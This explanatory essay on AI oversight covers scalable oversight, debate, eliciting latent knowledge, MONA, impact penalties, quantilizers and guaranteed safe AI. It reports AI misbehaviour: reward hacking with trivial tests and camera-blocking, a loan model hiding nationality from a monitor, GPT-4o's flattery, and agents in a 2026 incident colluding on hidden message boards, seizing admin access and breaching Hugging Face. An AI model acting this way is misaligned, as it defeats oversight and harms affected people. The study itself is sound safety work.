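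In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They had AI models play four games in which a weaker guard tries to stop a stronger opponent, and measured how skill at each game rises with general ability. They then estimated the guard's chance of success against an opponent rated 400 points higher. In the earlier chess formula, a player with that advantage scores 91%.

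| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |

Debate looks best, but the comparison favors it because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates also allow for intermediate steps, in which the guard checks a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next guard. Every step has to succeed, so three independent steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. The estimates come from simple games between models that are now old, and they assume that the measured trends continue. They are better evidence that oversight can weaken as the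 gap between the guard and the model it checks grows than of how well oversight works today.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can win by splitting a false claim into parts that nobody can check. Suppose the debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of these statements must be false. But finding out which would take more computing power than either has, and an honest opponent who must choose a range to challenge will almost certainly choose the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments obfuscated and note that they had appeared in earlier experiments.

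In their alternative, prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how probable each of them is.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. At each level, the prover earns reward in proportion to any error it has correctly pointed out.

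If one of ten claims is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, but the estimate for that claim is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to 0.01, so hiding a flaw gains the prover almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can make such estimates with not much more computing power than the prover has if each claim splits into only a few parts, because the power needed grows exponentially with the number of parts.

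However, the method also rejects some true arguments. An honest prover needs a stable argument to win reliably. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be mistaken before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Training also gets slower as ρ rises, because it takes roughly ρ^*d* debates with *d* levels to get a useful signal. For three levels, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when it is 100.

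This is a theorem, and testing whether it works in practice still requires training models this way. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main proof caused by an earlier definition of stability. The theorem guarantees only that training rewards correct answers on average, so the judge may still be wrong about some questions. It also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption and requires users of its method to supply two error rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly.

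Debate also works only if the models keep competing, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. For library A, though, the assumption that clearly fails is that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim.

### AI forecasters

When a debate depends on a probability, a forecasting system might be able to estimate it. AI systems now compete with good human forecasters on questions about current events, and one won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, in 2026. But a single win is partly luck, and the questions in such tournaments have clear answers that arrive within months.

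Several forecasters can be better than one if they differ. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different leading models forecast more accurately after reviewing each other's forecasts, while copies of one model did not improve.

The two tests of forecasting from training data described earlier are closer to an overseer's work. GPT-5.6 Sol beat machine-learning researchers in one, but leading models did little better than chance in the other.

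AI systems have no comparable record for forecasts 10 or 25 years ahead because they are too new. Researchers can't easily build one by asking today's models about the world after 1997, because the models' training text contains the answers. They would have to train a model only on older text.

A forecaster could plausibly estimate library A's share of new projects next quarter. It could also use the histories of similar libraries to estimate how often somebody finds a serious flaw, though not to predict which week someone will find one. An overseer has to think of the questions to ask, which the organisers do in forecasting tournaments.

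### Getting a model to report what it predicts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021), the ARC report with the tampered camera example, is about getting a model to report information that its answers leave out. One approach is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions about what the model predicts.

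In the earlier case, the assistant's training text included an obscure report of the flaw in A. The developer trains a reporter on questions that security specialists can answer. A reporter that passes on the model's information would do well in this training, but so would one that only predicts what a specialist would say. Their answers differ only when the specialists are wrong, as they are about A, and the developer has no correct answers to train on in those cases.

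Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the honest reporter and found a possible failure in each. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so some of these methods might still work in practice. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests training models directly to report their knowledge and intentions. It also argues that interpretability will remain useful, because a more capable model may get better at acting well in a test, but it is not clear that it will get better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

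Debate is another way to get the information. If Alice is a copy of the assistant, its parameters contain whatever the assistant learned from the bug report, and citing the report would help Alice win. It is an open question whether training would teach Alice to bring up a fact it doesn't readily recall.

Even with a perfect reporter, people could not judge some questions, such as whether they should welcome the software industry that AI models will have shaped in 30 years. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest leaving these questions to people in the future who know more. People today would judge only whether the near future keeps everyone safe and able to think for themselves, so that their successors can make the next decision. For library A, this year's overseer would ask whether firms could still replace it next year, when the next overseer would have another year of download counts to use.

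This makes each judgement easier, but all of them have to go right. If each monthly decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the next overseer unable to judge or correct the situation, the chance of this happening within ten years is about 11%. Gradual changes are a particular risk. A's share could rise by half a point a month, and each overseer could correctly say that firms would still be able to replace it next month, while the cost of replacing it kept growing.

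### Which effects this help can reach

AI help is most promising for effects that an expert would have foreseen. For example, a programmer who had never considered the security specialist's point about shared libraries could learn of it from an AI critic. The experiments with human judges support this use best, because they tested whether people could recognise facts that somebody already knew.

Effects that the model predicts but the overseer doesn't are harder to uncover. A debater or a reporter might reveal what the model predicts, but where no person knows the truth, the developer can't check that it has. For effects that nobody could have foreseen, a forecaster can at most estimate how often they happen, which would still help a developer decide how many firms should depend on one library.

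## Designs that need less foresight

Even good critics and forecasters can't foresee every effect. A developer can prepare for this by designing a system so that an unforeseen effect does little harm, or by training it so that it doesn't learn plans the overseer wouldn't understand. Each known design of this kind leaves the overseer less to forecast but requires other knowledge, which may also be hard to get.

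### When single mistakes are cheap

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only care about the model's average behaviour over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain. If the world changes and the model starts to behave badly, the developer can gather examples and retrain before much is lost, so nobody has to think of the difficult cases beforehand.

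Christiano makes this precise with three numbers. Let ρ be the most value that one decision can destroy, assuming the model behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on any given one, and let *T* be the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always does what people want, to within a constant multiple of

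ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1 and *k* is 100. Ignoring the constant, the limit after a million decisions is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. After a hundred million decisions, it is one cent per decision. If one decision could cost $1 million, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 billion, which is too high to be useful. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form only for error functions with a simple bowl shape. The error functions of neural networks don't have that shape, but Christiano expects the networks to behave similarly.

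Many real tasks fall outside the low-stakes setting. The update agent and Knight Capital's trading server, both described earlier, could do great damage before anyone could correct them. An agent might delete the only copy of some records or publish instructions for making a pathogen, and no later training would undo either. Christiano's definition also excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. A developer can bring some tasks into the setting with spending limits and backups, but not tasks where the harm comes from publishing information.

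Each suggestion of library A is a very low-stakes decision, but error correction fails there too, because nobody labels the suggestion an error. Christiano's argument assumes that the developer can score decisions correctly. He concedes that the right score may depend on facts that emerge years later, and warns that a situation can get worse through a thousand tiny steps, none of which people understand. If the assistant makes a million suggestions a day and the flaw takes eight years to surface, as Log4j's did, it will have made about 2.9 billion suggestions before anyone can learn from the first.

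One commenter on the post later wrote that the low-stakes problem was mostly solved. That seems too optimistic, since immediate ratings failed even on the minor mistakes of the shopping chatbots described earlier.

### Judging the work or the result

An overseer can score a program by running it and watching what happens (outcome feedback), or by reading it and asking the model to explain its choices (process feedback). Outcome feedback doesn't require the overseer to know why a program works, but it rewards anything that makes the result look good, including deleting users' complaints. If the developer discovers the deletions a month later and trains against them, the model may learn to stop deleting complaints, or to delete only those that nobody will miss.

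Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* contrasts training a model to write the code a particular person would write with training it to write whatever code achieves a goal, including code far better than a person could produce. The second approach can lead to surprising solutions, both good and bad, which are much less likely from a model that only imitates a person.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) regards outcome-only rewards as a significant weakness in long tasks and recommends more feedback on intermediate steps. It also describes agents that game such feedback by calling a tool they are supposed to use and then ignoring its output. Scoring steps is a form of foresight feedback and has the faults that the shopping experiment exposed.

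### Training that looks one step ahead

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to keep the benefits of process feedback while removing the incentive for long deceptive plans. They were concerned with multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps that are useless on their own.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow it:

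*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA drops all the later terms and adds the overseer's approval, *A*ₜ:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

Training then has four steps.

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment supplies any immediate reward, which is often zero.
3. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. Training adjusts the agent using only these two numbers.

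The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by learning steps that look useful to the overseer. In one test, the agent first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With some invented scores, the effect on the first step looks like this:

| Agent's tests | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
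| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward, but MONA favours thorough ones because it compares only the overseer's ratings of the tests, 0.8 for easy and 0.9 for thorough. The overseer only has to rate easy tests slightly lower, without needing to know that they set up a cheat.

### What MONA did in tests

Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, for the programming task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as checking only an empty list, and then code that did little more than pass them. It scored higher than the MONA model during training, but the MONA model's programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized.

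In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

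The monitor mattered little. *MONA three month later* reports that in one run the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it hid the information anyway. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. So a model can hide its reasoning even if the developer never penalized it for reasoning openly.

The last test was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push only one box into a hole, in view of a camera. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. In the data the team released, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs by the end of ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect approval score, it never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9% of runs. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that had already learned it.

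Farquhar and colleagues built these tiny environments so that multi-step cheating would be rewarded. The results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for such cheating, but only weak evidence about how a large agent would perform on a long, open-ended job. MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step, such as writing code that detects each test and prints the expected answer. The developer has to choose steps small enough to judge, and even one command from a very capable agent might be too large.

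### Who supplies the foresight?

The problem would return if an overseer based approval on a perfect simulation of the future. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment, where they had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to signal nationality, because the copy picked up the signal. Approval must therefore depend on whether a step looks sensible to a person, not on what actually follows.

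This conflicts with the advice of Liang and colleagues, who improved their shopping chatbot by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated it. The results are still compatible, because the chatbot exaggerated within a single conversation, a kind of cheating MONA can't fix, while the loan model's signals worked only through a later step. A developer who uses hindsight feedback to prevent false claims might therefore encourage longer schemes. Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight feedback for very capable systems and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against single-step cheating.

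The obvious objection to MONA is that the overseer still has to foresee where a step leads. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, discussed this in an interview with Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety. Filan argued that an overseer with partial foresight is the most dangerous kind. An overseer who can't see that a step will lead to a good result won't reward it for that, and one who sees that the result depends on cheating will reject the step. But an overseer who correctly expects a good result, and doesn't see the cheating, will approve. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a company, where the overseer can tell that the company will make money but can't tell how.

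Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in this way but thought such cases less likely than the other two. His main reply was that a plan to tamper with the score usually begins with a step that looks odd. The overseer approves of that step slightly less than of an honest one, so training moves the model away from it even if nobody works out what the step was for. An overseer's failure to imagine a scheme therefore does no harm by itself, because the model can learn the scheme only if its opening steps look as good as honest ones.

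This reply is sound for schemes that look odd, but Filan found a weakness in the programming experiment. If the overseer had scored the tests only for correctness, easy tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and MONA would not have favoured either. Lindner said that his team hadn't tried a rater that judged only correctness, and that the AI rater they used probably favoured thorough tests without being told to. The safety of the result therefore depended partly on that preference.

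The reply also applies only to effects that training would otherwise have encouraged. A coding assistant that prefers library A isn't setting up a later reward, and each suggestion looks fine to the overseer, so MONA would train the assistant to keep suggesting it.

### What the restriction costs

A method that reinforces only what the overseer finds sensible will also miss good ideas that the overseer finds strange. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to experts but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

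The loss in performance may be moderate, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lindner finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. Filan pointed out that Lee Sedol took AlphaGo's move 37 seriously as soon as he saw it. Filan also suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur, which would give a much better idea of the loss than arguing about one move.

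*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a less idealised overseer on the grid with the camera, replacing the perfect approval score with one learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setup once. He acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. It does suggest that the main difficulty is getting good approval scores.

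In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct cheating. That advice quickly became outdated. In the MIRI report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks by AI agents, though he finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

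### Penalties for side effects

MONA restricts which plans an agent learns. Another approach lets the agent plan freely but penalizes it for changes the task doesn't require. The overseer then doesn't have to list every object the agent shouldn't break.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It measures how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach, compared with what would have been reachable had it done nothing. If *R*(*s* → *x*) is how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the state that inaction would have led to, then

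penalty = average over all states *x* of max(0, *R*(*b* → *x*) − *R*(*s* → *x*)).

The agent maximises its reward minus β times this penalty, where β is a number the developer chooses.

Suppose a robot on a small grid has to reach a door, but a box is in the way. The robot can push the box but can't pull it. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A detour takes two more steps, each of which lowers the robot's reward by 0.1, and leaves the box on open floor, where the robot can push it back. Say the box has four possible positions and the robot has ten for each of them, which makes 40 states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 40. With the box in the corner, it can reach only ten, so the penalty is 30/40, or 0.75. The detour has no penalty. The robot therefore takes the detour if the weighted penalty, 0.75β, is more than the 0.2 it loses to the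 extra steps, which is true for any β above about 0.27, and its designers don't have to specify that the box matters.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, measures a change in the agent's abilities. The developer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it should not pursue, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is that estimate for goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, then, apart from a scaling factor,

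penalty = average over the goals of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

With three invented goals, the same robot's choice looks like this:

| Extra goal | Do nothing | Push box into corner | Push box onto open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the middle of the room | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Box in the corner | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Robot at the window | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average change | – | 0.33 | 0.07 |

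If the robot subtracts the whole penalty from its reward, the detour lowers the reward by 0.07 plus 0.2 for the extra steps, which is less than 0.33. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals led to cautious behaviour in small grids. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalises gains as well as losses. A robot that picked up a master key would be penalised for becoming better at many goals at once, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

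Comparing the present with a world in which the robot never acted can lead it to undo its own work. If its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, the vase would have broken in that world, so the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when an agent driving a car lets go of the wheel.

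### The butterfly problem

On a grid, a robot can leave everything but the box alone, but in the real world any action moves air. Because weather is chaotic, that is enough to change the position of nearly every cloud a year later. If the agent were penalized for each detail that differed from what would have happened otherwise, speaking a word and demolishing a building would receive about the same enormous penalty, as would every other action.

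Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein dealt with this in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI. Their AI maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures how well it does its task, *R* measures how much switching it on changes the world, and μ sets how much that change counts. One proposal is to describe the world by a very long list of facts that people could check, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, rather than by the position of every molecule. The AI then compares its forecasts of these facts with and without it switched on.

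Comparing forecasts instead of outcomes solves much of the problem, because chaos affects the world in the same way whether or not the AI acts. Suppose the question is whether air pressure in Dhaka will be above its median at noon a year from now. The answer may well differ depending on whether the AI acts, and if the two results were unrelated, they would differ half the time. But the best forecast is 50% in both cases, so the predicted impact is zero. If the AI planned to build something that changed the region's climate, the forecasts would differ and the AI would be penalized.

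This solution doesn't penalize effects that the forecaster can't predict, whether they are trivial or disastrous. That is a drawback for an overseer worried about unforeseen effects. The AI itself can be the forecaster, and it may foresee effects that the overseer doesn't, but the overseer then needs reason to trust its forecasts.

The long list also has to include what matters. A list that included the share of firms using each library would record A's growth, but with 10,000 firms, one more user raises A's share by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The penalty on a single suggestion would be negligible unless the developer set it very high, and then the assistant might avoid useful changes too. A cap on the total share would work better, but the overseer would need a count across all firms.

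### Choosing a good option at random

A machine that always takes the highest-scoring option will take one whose score is wrong, as the theorems on flawed rewards showed. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a milder optimiser, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a company's employees would write, ranks those plans by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

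Suppose *q* is 1%. The quantilizer could draw 1,000 plans of the kind employees write and choose one of the best ten. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was among employees, which gives a limit on harm:

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If one employee plan in a million leads to disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's choices will. This holds even if every disastrous plan gets the top score, and the overseer doesn't have to know what the disaster is. Taylor proved that no method with the same protection against every possible harm achieves a higher expected score.

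The limit is stricter than the KL penalty discussed earlier, under which a rare answer could become ten million times more likely with almost no increase in the penalty. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% can make an answer at most 100 times more likely.

However, the overseer has to know that the base distribution is safe enough, and establishing a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The limit also weakens over several decisions. If the quantilizer chooses each step separately with *q* = 10%, a harm that takes three particular steps can become 1,000 times as likely. A quantilizer also needs a small *q* to choose unusual ideas reliably. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times, so a quantilizer based on human play would choose it reliably only with *q* at about 0.01%, where the guarantee allows 10,000 times the usual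 harm.

With library A, the harm depends on many choices together. Half of all programmers would choose A, so a quantilizer with *q* = 50% may choose it every time. If it does, each choice is still at most twice as likely as before, but the chance that thousands of firms all choose A rises from almost zero to certainty. A single limit on the whole set of choices would prevent this, but the developer would have to treat thousands of separate requests as one decision.

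### Proof instead of foresight

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more ambitious design in 2024 under the name guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

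The proof may give a probability, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. People can check a proof without understanding how the AI found it, so the AI can be far more capable than they are. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, for the reasons given earlier.

In the notation used earlier, the world model has to supply *g* and *w*, which an overseer doesn't have. The proof covers only the modelled world. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, a proof that the risk is below one in a million guarantees only that the true risk is below about 1%.

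Andrew Dickson made the main criticism in August 2024, arguing that proofs are about symbols, while many of the dangers people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve systems far too complex to model and too detailed to measure. Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model of a power station can let demand take any value within a wide range, and engineers can prove that the power stays on across that range. They already work this way with aircraft and bridges. This reply works for machines with a limited job, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant whose outputs reach millions of people, because nobody knows what range would cover their reactions.

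Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave Dalrymple a £59 million programme to develop the tools. Bengio and colleagues worked out how an AI unsure which theory of the world is true could limit its risk by giving weight to pessimistic theories that still fit the evidence. They assume that the true theory is among those the AI considers. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which helps with the verifier. World models of society have not improved comparably, and better proofs don't make up for a missing fact about *w*.

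To prove that the coding assistant's suggestions will never expose half of all firms to one flaw, the developer would need a model of how firms choose and replace software. A conservative proof might be feasible if the developer assumed that every firm followed every suggestion and capped A's share of the suggestions accordingly.

### What the overseer still has to know

| Design | What the overseer no longer has to foresee | What the overseer still has to know |
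|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes setting | Which unusual situations will arise | That no few decisions can do lasting harm, and which past decisions were bad |
| MONA | Schemes whose opening steps look odd or useless | Whether each step is sensible, and how large a step is safe |
| Impact penalty | Which particular things the agent might damage | Which facts to track, what to compare them with, and whether the forecasts are sound |
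| Quantilizer | What the harmful options are | How often the base distribution causes harm, and which choices belong together |
| Guaranteed safe AI | How the AI will act | A sound world model and a correct statement of what is acceptable |

An overseer can establish some of the things in the last column by ordinary work. A company can confirm that an agent's account holds no more than $1,000, or that a test server has no connection to the others. It is much harder to know that a list of important facts is complete, or that a world model omits nothing important. It therefore makes sense to start by limiting what the agent can reach where possible, and to use the more elaborate designs for tasks that can't be limited this way.

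The designs can also support each other. A spending limit keeps ρ small, and MONA removes the incentive to get around the limit over several steps. For library A, a cap on its share of suggestions would do more than any of the training methods, and nobody would need to forecast when someone will find a flaw. Someone must still set the cap, and a developer that adopts one makes its product a little less convenient for customers, which its competitors may not do. Cold Takes guesses that AI systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful and useful than systems with them. If so, how long developers keep the limits will depend on how cautious they are willing to be.

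## Noticing and correcting effects after release

An overseer who can't foresee an effect may still be able to notice it early and undo it. To do this, developers release a new model to a few users first, monitor what it does, collect incident reports, and return to the previous version (a rollback) if something goes wrong. As with the earlier method for steering a chaotic system, the corrections must come soon enough.

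### How much time a correction has

Suppose harm begins at size *H*, doubles every *d* days, and becomes irreversible when it reaches *C*. It gets there after log₂(*C*/*H*) doublings, so the developer must notice and repair it within

*T* = *d* × log₂(*C*/*H*).

For example, a faulty agent could corrupt one company's records, and the fault could spread to other companies. Once it has reached 1,000 of them, too few clean copies remain to restore the corrupted records. Going from one company to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so the developer has about ten days if the number of affected companies doubles every day, but only about ten hours if it doubles every hour. A team that needs three days to notice the fault and two to repair it would be in time with daily doubling and more than four days late with hourly doubling.

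Slowing the spread helps more than adding reserves. Having enough clean copies for 10,000 companies instead of 1,000 would give the team only 3.3 more doublings, whereas halving the growth rate would double all the time available. Because the spread is exponential, noticing late also leaves the team little time. If the team doesn't notice the fault until 250 companies have it, only two doublings remain before it reaches 1,000. That takes two days if the number doubles daily, or two hours if it doubles hourly.

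Many harms don't follow this pattern. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file leaves no time, while harm that grows by a fixed amount each day can leave much more than the formula gives. The formula also applies only if someone recognises the harm, and nobody does in the library example.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release keeps *H* small. If the initial harm is proportional to the number of users, starting with 1% of them adds about 6.6 doubling times to the time available. It also gives the developer plenty of cases to study. When people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, 1% of users would have sent about 25 million, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 messages would have appeared about 250 times a day. A fault that occurs once in a billion messages would have appeared about every 40 days, so a one-week trial would probably have missed it.

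The first users also need to resemble the later ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

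A small first stage would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, but some harms don't appear in a small trial. If only 1% of programmers have the assistant that prefers library A, the library's share of new choices rises by 0.1 percentage points, compared with ten if all programmers had it, and nothing goes wrong for any of the programmers in the trial.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that it had released on 24 and 25 April to users of ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It has published two accounts of the rollback. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model as overly flattering and agreeable. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

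The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users give them 0.5 and 0.9.

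| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer until the weight on the main signal falls below two-thirds, and then it favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name flattery as the problem. No test in the release process measured flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI launched the new version despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

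The A/B test was a staged release, and it failed because it measured users' approval of the answers, the same thing the new training had overemphasised. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

Staff watched early use and users' feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback to the old model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and staff took roughly three of them to notice the problem. The rollback couldn't undo anything people had done on the new model's advice.

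OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when metrics look good, to test for flattery, and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would be a step towards hindsight feedback. The company acknowledges that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Real use exposed the problem in this case because flattery is easy to see in a conversation.

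### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Effects can also begin before a release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The dates in the table come mainly from that account and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The last row includes an allegation from a lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

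| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training set up a shared message board and reach the internet | 12 to 26 May | Around 26 May, by one internal team | August |
| Agents gain administrator access to a shared OpenAI server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent found on 5 July | August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
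| Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | August |
| An agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | Late September |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, and a rebuilt server replaced it. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the managers running the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The repair didn't change the agents' behaviour. Hacking tests resumed on 7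 July, and by the next day the agents had made a new board.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had reported losing. They would probably have taken longer to make the match without Hugging Face's public announcement.

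Stopping the model took longer than finding it. OpenAI ended the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July the company halted the main model's training and use. On 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. All of these copies were inside one company, whereas a developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall them.

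### What an outside investigation could check

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. In that period, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

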